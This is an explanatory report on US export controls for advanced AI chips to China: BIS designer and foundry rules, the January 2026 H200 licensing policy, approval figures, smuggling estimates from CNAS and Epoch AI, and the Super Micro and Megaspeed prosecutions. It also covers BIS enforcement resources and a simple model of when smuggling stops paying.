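- **A trusted designer.** BIS "approved" 33 companies by name, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A designer with its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries could instead be "authorized" if it had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agreed to quarterly reporting by the foundry.
- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry could confirm that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a processor into several dies doesn't help.
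- **A check by an approved packager.** One of 24 listed packaging companies could confirm the count instead.

For an authorized designer, the foundry also fills in a know-your-customer (KYC) form. It covers whether the business is real, whether it is on a government watch list, and whether it seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. If a "yes" answer remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

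Authorization was meant to be temporary. Designers had to apply for approval by April 13, 2026, and would then keep their authorized status for only 180 days. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

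The House Select Committee on the CCP complained that a Chinese designer could get around the transistor checks and obtain more performance than export controls allow, either by keeping a chip just under 30 billion transistors or by leaving out high-bandwidth memory to qualify for a higher limit. It wanted BIS to abolish both exceptions.

The interim final rule of November 2026 is mainly about renting computing power abroad, but it also partly addresses this problem. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the Bureau wants oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. According to a Korean trade press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), transistor checks by foundries and packagers no longer help designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Singapore,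 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. (D:1 and D:4 are further lists of countries under tighter export rules.) These designers can now use only the trusted-designer route.

A Chinese designer can't use that route either, because the 2025 rule bars companies headquartered in D:5 countries from both kinds of trusted status. Its foundry would need a license to make even a modest chip on one of these processes. A genuine Singaporean start-up would also struggle. Singapore isn't among the places whose designers can be authorized, so the firm must get onto the approved list or its foundry must obtain a license. 이 writes that small designers had been the main users of the transistor checks, and Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers may lose their orders.

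This is an improvement on relying on the customer's word, and it would have caught an order placed openly by a Chinese firm such as Sophgo. It is weaker against a front company whose owners are well hidden. Morrison Foerster notes that the affected routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A designer in Taiwan or Europe with a secret Chinese backer would therefore look eligible until somebody found the backer. A foundry has limited means to investigate this and earns money from the order.

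### What remains for courts, companies and allies

Licensing can control foundry orders because BIS can hold the manufacturer responsible. The employer is likewise responsible under a deemed export license, but the license can govern only the release it permits, not what the engineer later does with the knowledge.

BIS can also regulate some hiring. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a license for activities that support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no controlled item is involved. In a study for CSIS, Allen and Goldston find that US allies mostly have no equivalent rule. A Dutch or Japanese engineer might therefore be able to help run an advanced Chinese chip plant without the license an American would need.

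Allies rely more on laws against theft, and several have strengthened them. Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect listed "core" technologies, with up to 12 years in prison for taking them for a foreign power and up to 10 for taking them for use abroad. The second offense doesn't depend on which country benefits, so prosecutors could use the Act in the Tokyo Electron case. South Korea sets a minimum prison sentence of three years for leaking a core technology abroad. In July 2025 it raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won and changed the law so that prosecutors need only show that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad. The Netherlands extended its espionage law in May 2025 to cover passing sensitive information to a foreign government even if it isn't a state secret.

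These laws work best while the suspect and the evidence are still in the country. A court in Seoul can jail a returning engineer but can't stop a plant in Hefei from using the stolen process. Civil suits have the same weakness. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in California against XTAL, a firm founded by former employees, but XTAL was already bankrupt.

Companies therefore have to do much of the protection themselves. TSMC caught unusual file access because it was monitoring for it, whereas Google found most of Ding's copying months after it had ended. Such monitoring costs money and annoys staff, and it would not have caught a Samsung researcher who copied information by hand. Plants can also divide a process among teams so that few people know all of it, but engineers improve yields partly by sharing what they learn across those teams.

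## How does the risk of theft or diversion enter a licensing decision?

An official who reviews an application to export AI chips has usually never seen the buyer's data center. The exporter supplies most of the information about the sale and often has to get it from the buyer. Reviewers in four departments compare that account with what the government knows from its own sources. They can then approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

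### From filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to send 75,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. Its application to BIS states the chip's classification, the quantity and value, who will receive and use the chips, and for what purpose. Nvidia also has to look into any "red flags", the EAR's term for warning signs such as a customer that has no business background or is evasive about how it will use the goods. If an exporter deliberately avoids learning of a problem, BIS can treat it as having known.

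Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and Part 750 of the EAR govern the next steps. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and each then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. The government is supposed to settle the application or send it to the President within 90 days, but several things pause that period, including a pre-license check, in which American officials abroad try to confirm that the buyer exists and is reliable.

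BIS's enforcement analysts compare the names in an application with law-enforcement and intelligence records, and the other departments consult their own. An agency may know, for example, that the Shanghai company shares a director with a missile institute. Nvidia would probably not learn this if it was classified. Intelligence officials also attend the committees that settle disputes, but they have no vote.

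If the departments disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, hears the other departments and decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. This appeal must come from an official whose post requires Senate confirmation, or from someone acting in such a post. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. A Pentagon analyst who distrusts the Shanghai company therefore needs a political appointee to appeal, and the Pentagon then needs other departments to vote with it.

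BIS can approve a license with conditions, such as a smaller quantity, a required location for the chips, a ban on resale, limits on who may use them, or required reports and later inspections. It can also suspend or revoke the license. Under the Export Control Reform Act, an exporter can be fined twice the transaction's value for a violation, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS has much less power over a buyer in China. It can put the buyer on the Entity List to block later purchases, but it can't get the chips back.

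### Who has to prove what

Reviewers rarely have proof that a buyer will pass chips on to someone else. More often they have a doubt, such as when a Shanghai company might have a large shareholder whose own backers nobody can identify. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter has to remove that doubt and also show an exceptional reason for the sale. Under case-by-case review, an official who wants to refuse the license has to argue that the doubt is serious enough to justify refusal.

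Neither policy works like a burden of proof in court, because no regulation specifies how likely diversion must be before BIS should refuse a license, and the Act exempts licensing from most ordinary judicial review. An exporter facing refusal gets BIS's reasons, has 20 days to respond and can appeal within the Commerce Department. Outsiders who think an approval is reckless cannot appeal it, and they seldom learn of it because license applications are confidential.

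The January 2026 policy for the H200 and similar chips is a compromise between the two. An exporter gets case-by-case review only if it submits certifications about the chips and the buyer, or commits to submit them before export. Otherwise the presumption of denial still applies.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) followed on January 13, and the rule took effect two days later. Its main requirements address quite different risks:

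| Requirement | Risk it addresses | Who supplies and checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | China obtains more advanced chips | The exporter states the figures; a laboratory tests them |
| Exports of no more than 50 percent of US shipments | China's computing power grows too fast | The exporter reports its sales; BIS can check them |
| Sufficient US supply | American customers wait longer for chips | The exporter certifies this with data; BIS can check it |
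| Independent US testing | The exporter ships a faster chip than the license describes | The laboratory certifies the result to the exporter, who sends it to BIS |
| Customer screening | Military or blacklisted users gain access | The buyer describes its procedures; BIS can check them |
| Physical security | Someone removes chips or breaks in | The exporter describes the buyer's measures; BIS can check them |
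| List of remote users | The buyer rents computing power to someone undisclosed | The buyer names them; BIS can screen the names |

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not specify how often it will conduct inspections. It needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer in China.

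**The performance ceilings.** The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well below the ceilings on both measures. AMD's MI325X is much closer, with a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 20,919, based on the 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second that AMD advertises without sparsity. BIS seems to have set the ceilings to include these two chips and exclude newer ones such as Nvidia's GB300, whose TPP is 60,000. The exporter must also report how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, but the rule doesn't limit that speed or the number of chips a buyer may join into one cluster.

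The volume cap limits the computing power of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, since the product's launch. To fill a first Chinese order of 75,000 H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 150,000 to American customers. The cap also rules out another chip designed only for China, like the H20, because a product with no American sales has no allowance. Each product has its own allowance, however, so a Chinese company could buy AMD chips after Nvidia had used up the allowance for the H200. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries do not count toward the cap.

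The US supply certification has little to do with theft or diversion. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American users' chips of the same or a more advanced generation. BIS can check delivery dates, but it would be much harder to establish what TSMC would otherwise have made on the same production line.

**Laboratory testing.** The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, not be controlled from Macau or a D:5 country, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It must test every shipment in the United States but may test only a sample of the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to import the chips first, and JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that Nvidia must then pay a 25 percent duty. The Constitution forbids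 taxes on exports, so importing the chips also gives the government a lawful way to take its share of the sales.

Testing is the only requirement for which the rule itself provides an independent check, and it addresses a fairly small risk. Nvidia has little reason to ship a faster chip than its license describes, since doing so would risk its whole export business. Testing before export can't show whether a chip is later moved from the Shanghai company's data center to a military institute, where it would work just as well. To discover that, BIS would need inspections or a way to locate chips remotely, and the rule requires neither.

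**Customer screening.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer must describe how it will keep such users out. This screening depends on up-to-date government lists. In July 2026, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters, Representative Gregory Meeks criticized the Commerce Department because it had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

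The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard for guards, locks or inventories. Reviewers have to judge whether the description is adequate and whether to believe it.

**Remote users.** The exporter must list each customer the buyer intends to rent the chips to if that customer or its ultimate parent is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this could mean listing most of its business customers, and the list would soon be out of date. A shell company in Malaysia with a hidden Chinese owner might never appear on it.

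Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the rule's ban on giving trained models to undisclosed users would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed chips unless BIS agreed. BIS would have trouble enforcing the ban, because published weights do not show which chips the developer used.

The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If the Shanghai company wanted the same H200s for a subsidiary in Singapore, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial. The presumption also applies if someone already holding H200s abroad wants to send them to China.

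### What BIS approved

The public normally knows little about the results because the Act protects license data. But the Act allows a congressional committee to release the data when secrecy would be against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced such a release on November 19. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The figures cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

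BIS tables dated May 11 list several of the buyers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent could each obtain 150,000 chips from the two suppliers combined, about two thirds as many AI chips as xAI's Colossus cluster held in June 2025.

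The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such cap. Exporters had sought 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its affiliates, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), so BIS approved about 8 percent of that request. Such a cut limits the computing power a company can gain, but it does less to address the risk of diversion, since 75,000 chips would still be a very large loss.

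Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. The approvals do not necessarily break the rule, because the Pentagon's list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy, and the EAR define military users separately. Some of the companies were also added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Tencent called its listing a mistake in January 2025.

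Even so, one department was approving large sales to companies that another department had publicly linked to China's military. Reviewers could defend those approvals if they had found that the chips would stay in civilian data centers, but the published figures do not show whether they made such a finding.

The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, though both companies wanted to make the sale and could not see the government's intelligence. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix. Maginfra is one of the companies in the AMD firmware dispute. Mast called both companies fake but left open whether BIS had approved sales to them. The New York Times had reported earlier in November that they had empty offices and ties to companies under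 national security sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes the two companies in that investigation as already cleared. Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix answered CNBC's requests for comment. These are still allegations, but a pre-license visit should have been able to show whether an office was empty.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took a more favorable view. He told CNBC that BIS seemed to have approved about one in four and was not approving everything "willy nilly". The ratio is correct for chips, at 26 percent. It is less useful as evidence of how carefully officials examined each buyer, since they could have reached it just by cutting quantities.

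### The reported pressure on staff

On the day of the committee's release, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says two of them said he had told staff in some cases to approve exports over other departments' objections. Five days earlier, NPR's *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) had reported that Commerce was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

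The claims about Kessler come from unnamed sources. The closest BIS has come to answering them publicly is a statement to CNBC about the committee's records, in which a spokesperson said decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This doesn't contradict the allegation, because BIS can consult a department and then overrule it. Nvidia told CNBC that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

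The procedure allows a license to be approved over an objection, since the chair of the Operating Committee may rule against the Pentagon and the Pentagon may decide not to appeal. It would be more serious if BIS staff had issued licenses without letting a dispute reach the committee, because the other departments would then have had no way to stop a sale.

### How many chips arrived

For months, almost no licensed H200s shipped to China. In February 2026, a Commerce enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS's tables from May mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200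 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had been restricting imports, so the low sales earlier in the year are not evidence that American conditions were strict.

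Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the approval and sales figures. At least 300,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. BIS may have approved more after May and Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the 600,000 estimate may be too high.

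If the estimate is roughly right, the stockpile is a diversion risk. The chips have already passed their laboratory tests and left the United States. The January rule requires descriptions of security at the buyer's premises, but these chips have not arrived there.

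## How many chips are smuggled, and how much of it is caught?

Unlike the licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, most chips that smugglers take to China have never gone through a license review. Through 2025, an exporter could send chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or was on a restricted list, so a front company that hid its owners could simply order them. Nobody has a reliable count of how many chips moved on to China from there. Researchers estimate the number from court papers, journalism and online advertisements, and their ranges are very wide.

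### From Nvidia to the final user

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build them into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy them. Some buy from the server maker, some directly from Nvidia, and others through distributors. The few large distributors rarely sell to the final user. They supply resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

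How much Nvidia knows about a buyer depends on how the chips are sold. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If a reseller sells a few servers from stock, Nvidia may never learn the buyer's name.

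The EAR bind foreign resellers too, but a company is responsible for what happens after its sale only if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the buyer meant to divert the chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists red flags from recent cases and BIS guidance, such as a customer whose building lacks the power and cooling to run the servers, or a payment from a company that appears nowhere in the shipping documents.

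Each seller mostly sees the red flags of its own customer. A distributor that supplies a reseller with a clean record has little reason to ask about the reseller's customers. The reseller is better placed to notice that something is wrong, but it may be a small foreign firm that can close before anyone investigates. The Justice Department may need another country to arrest and extradite its owner. Nvidia and the big server makers are easy to find and have money to pay fines, but they are several sales away from the diversion.

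Grunewald and Fist argue that the law rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. Criminal penalties require a willful violation. BIS can impose civil fines without proving knowledge but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into red flags and diversion follows. Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". BIS could respond to widespread smuggling by restricting sales to the transit countries, so Nvidia has a reason to oppose smuggling in general, but it has less reason to investigate a particular customer who pays on time.

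### Two estimates, 140,000 and 660,000

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modeled two routes. In one, many small vendors buy from resellers through shell companies. In the other, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia acts as a front, buying chips in bulk and sending some of them to China.

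For the vendor route, the two researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors advertising in 2024, so they assumed a range of 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips a year and the highest give 1.8 million, so the result is very uncertain. They used a computer to draw random values from these ranges many times and find which totals were most likely. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites, found 132 listings for banned chips and inferred a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

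*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives a larger estimate. Its median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Most of the gap between CNAS's 140,000 and Epoch's 660,000 comes from what they count. The CNAS figure is the number of chips smuggled in 2024, while Epoch's covers all smuggling through 2025 and measures computing power, so a newer B200 counts as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch's median is 169,000 chips, only about a fifth above the CNAS figure. Epoch estimates 280,000 chips for 2025, about half of them from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Neither study counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

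Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this sum because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method, which CNAS had also used, multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor and gave 700,000. Epoch then averaged the simulated results, giving the first method more weight. The combined median is nearer the higher figure because both distributions have a long tail of large values, which pulls up the average.

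The CNAS and Epoch estimates for 2024 share sources, so their closeness is weaker support for either than it would be if they were independent. Epoch took its number of vendors for that year and most of its range for their sales from CNAS, and both teams relied on many of the same news stories. Almost nine tenths of the 282,000 from Epoch's other method comes from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and the reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

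The largest assumption is the share of smuggling that prosecutors and reporters find. Epoch used a median of about 25 percent, and gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. It had no direct evidence for this rate, so it borrowed from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find roughly a quarter to a third of offenses. If the true share were 10 percent, the total would be far higher.

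Customs data offer a more independent check. In an analysis of September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. One would expect such a gap if sellers misdeclare servers as they leave Malaysia and buyers declare them correctly in China, where it is legal to sell them. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The comparison can't settle the total, because it covers only one route and some of the servers may have held ordinary processors, but it does make the lowest CNAS figures hard to believe.

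### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed the largest chip smuggling case so far, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). They charged three men connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The indictment alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing them on to China.

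Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of this to China, in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that "most of the servers" went there.

The most troubling allegation for license enforcement is that smugglers tried to deceive an inspector. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, prosecutors allege that Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see equipment that was already in China. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's law firm during the visit. If this is true, the smugglers were prepared for an on-site inspection, which critics often ask the government to carry out.

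Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea does not establish the guilt of the others.

On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse Shao, Liaw and Chang of conspiring to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and that Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Megaspeed. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed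 from its business since February 2025. Megaspeed said in November that its business is lawful.

Epoch's April estimate may also count some chips twice. It treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations as involving different chips because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers, but the new indictment raises the possibility that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed.

### Other cases

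The other main American prosecutions are much smaller. The last three rows of the table are based on Morrison Foerster and show where those cases stood in early 2026.

| Case | Charges | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (March and December 2026) | Conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
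| Operation Gatekeeper (December 2025) | Exporting and trying to export controlled chips to China and Hong Kong | At least $160 million of chips | One guilty plea, others charged |
| Janford Realtor (November 2025) | Conspiring to export chips illegally through a Florida front company | Nearly $4 million in payments from China | Four people charged |
| ALX Solutions (August 2025) | Knowingly exporting chips without a license | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Two people charged |

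In March 2026, prosecutors also brought a case over an alleged $170 million scheme, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

Other governments have begun to act too. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 in connection with $390 million of servers that had gone to Malaysia. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). That August, Taiwan indicted nine people accused of helping to forge documents for server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that they included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees.

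In the Malaysian case, unusually, officers seized the servers before they left the country. If each of the 72 servers held the standard eight chips, the shipment contained 576, while Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is equivalent to more than 5,000 smuggled chips a week. Investigators usually catch smugglers later, when the chips are already running in data centers in China. They may then uncover years of earlier sales, so Epoch's detection rate can be fairly high even though those chips were not intercepted.

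### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025. It was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement across all controlled products, not just chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers earned more than double that amount from three reported deals.

BIS's budget has since grown. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress approved a 23 percent increase, which would bring the total to about $235 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but the bill was still in draft in the committee on November 12. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would not close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources, and they also point to its outdated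 technology.

Staffing was even thinner abroad. When CNAS published its paper in June 2025, BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. One handled inspections, investigations and outreach to companies across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also limit what its officers can do inside China, where the smuggled chips end up.

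BIS made on the order of 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide in the early 2020s, across all controlled goods. Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 would fill more than 20,000 eight-chip servers. Officers can therefore check only a few sites, but they sometimes choose well. ALX Solutions, for example, had failed a BIS check in Singapore before prosecutors charged its operators.

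Company inspections have also failed. A single visit can show only where a chip is that day. The Information reported in 2024 on a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s, large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff. As Grunewald and Fist retell the story, the chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center, where an inspector could have seen them, and then went to China.

### When does smuggling stop paying?

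A simple calculation shows how much enforcement would be enough. Suppose a smuggler gains *g* from a shipment that nobody detects and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. The average result is:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

A smuggler's expected profit falls to zero when p = g / (g + L), where p is the chance of being caught, g is the gain from succeeding and L is the loss from being caught. With a gain of $10 million and a loss of $40 million, the threshold is 10 / 50, or 20 percent. If the chance of being caught is higher than that, the smuggler loses money on average and should stop.

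Epoch's median detection rate of 25 percent is just above this threshold, so at that rate the smuggler would lose an average of $2.5 million per shipment. At 10 percent, the bottom of Epoch's range, the same shipment would earn $5 million on average. The evidence on detection alone therefore can't show whether enforcement deters smuggling.

The 25 percent rate may also be too high for this purpose, because Epoch's rate includes smuggling that only journalists have uncovered, and press exposure does not by itself cause a $40 million loss. If half of the exposed smugglers suffer the full loss, the effective chance of that loss is 12.5 percent and the shipment is again profitable, by $3.75 million on average.

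The formula assumes that smugglers know the odds of being caught and care only about the average result. Many people would give up a profitable trade to avoid even a small risk of prison, while others underestimate the risk because nobody they know has been caught. The formula also treats each shipment separately, but a smuggler caught on the tenth may keep the profits from the first nine unless a court can find and seize them.

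The loss also varies greatly from person to person. An American executive risks a long prison sentence, while a broker in Shenzhen who never travels may lose only the shipment, or often nothing if the authorities learn of it a year later. If the broker stands to lose $5 million instead of $40 million, the threshold rises from 20 to 67 percent. Two of the four men charged in the Super Micro case are beyond the reach of prosecutors for now.

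The profit margin matters just as much. Epoch says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a smuggler who risks losing only the goods would profit on average until the authorities seized a third to a half of all shipments. But Grunewald and Fist found reports that smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States. If the margin is only 10 percent, seizing one shipment in eleven would eliminate the profit. Both could be right for different months, since prices rise when a new restriction cuts off legal supply.

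Smugglers' behavior suggests that the risk of being caught was too low to deter them, at least through 2025. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025. Part of that increase came from the H20 restrictions of April 2025, which raised demand and therefore the potential profit from smuggling. Most of the large prosecutions began after that, and there is no good estimate yet of whether they have reduced the trade.

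BIS could deter companies with a much lower detection rate than it would need to deter brokers. A server maker that earned $10 million on an illegal $100 million sale would risk a maximum civil fine of $200 million, twice the sale's value. At that fine, detecting just under 5 percent of such sales would wipe out the expected profit. BIS has imposed fines that large before. In 2023 the American hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling to Huawei. But the 5 percent figure holds only if BIS overcomes its reported reluctance to fine companies that ignore red flags.

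## What did the Megaspeed affair reveal?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips within three years. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have investigated whether it broke export controls, and Singapore has investigated it over possible false declarations. In November 2026 the case came to involve Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because of his relationship with Alice Huang (no family relation), a former head of Megaspeed. As of December 8, 2026, American prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, Nvidia or either Huang.

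### A large buyer with unclear funding

World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* summarizes an October 2025 New York Times investigation of Megaspeed. According to the summary, Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese video game company whose backers included state-supported investors, and soon spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $2 billion would buy roughly 65,000 chips, not far short of the 75,000 that BIS later allowed Nvidia to sell to Alibaba.

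Most of the chips came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions for aiding China's military. This route was not necessarily illegal, because Entity List restrictions did not then apply automatically to a listed company's subsidiaries.

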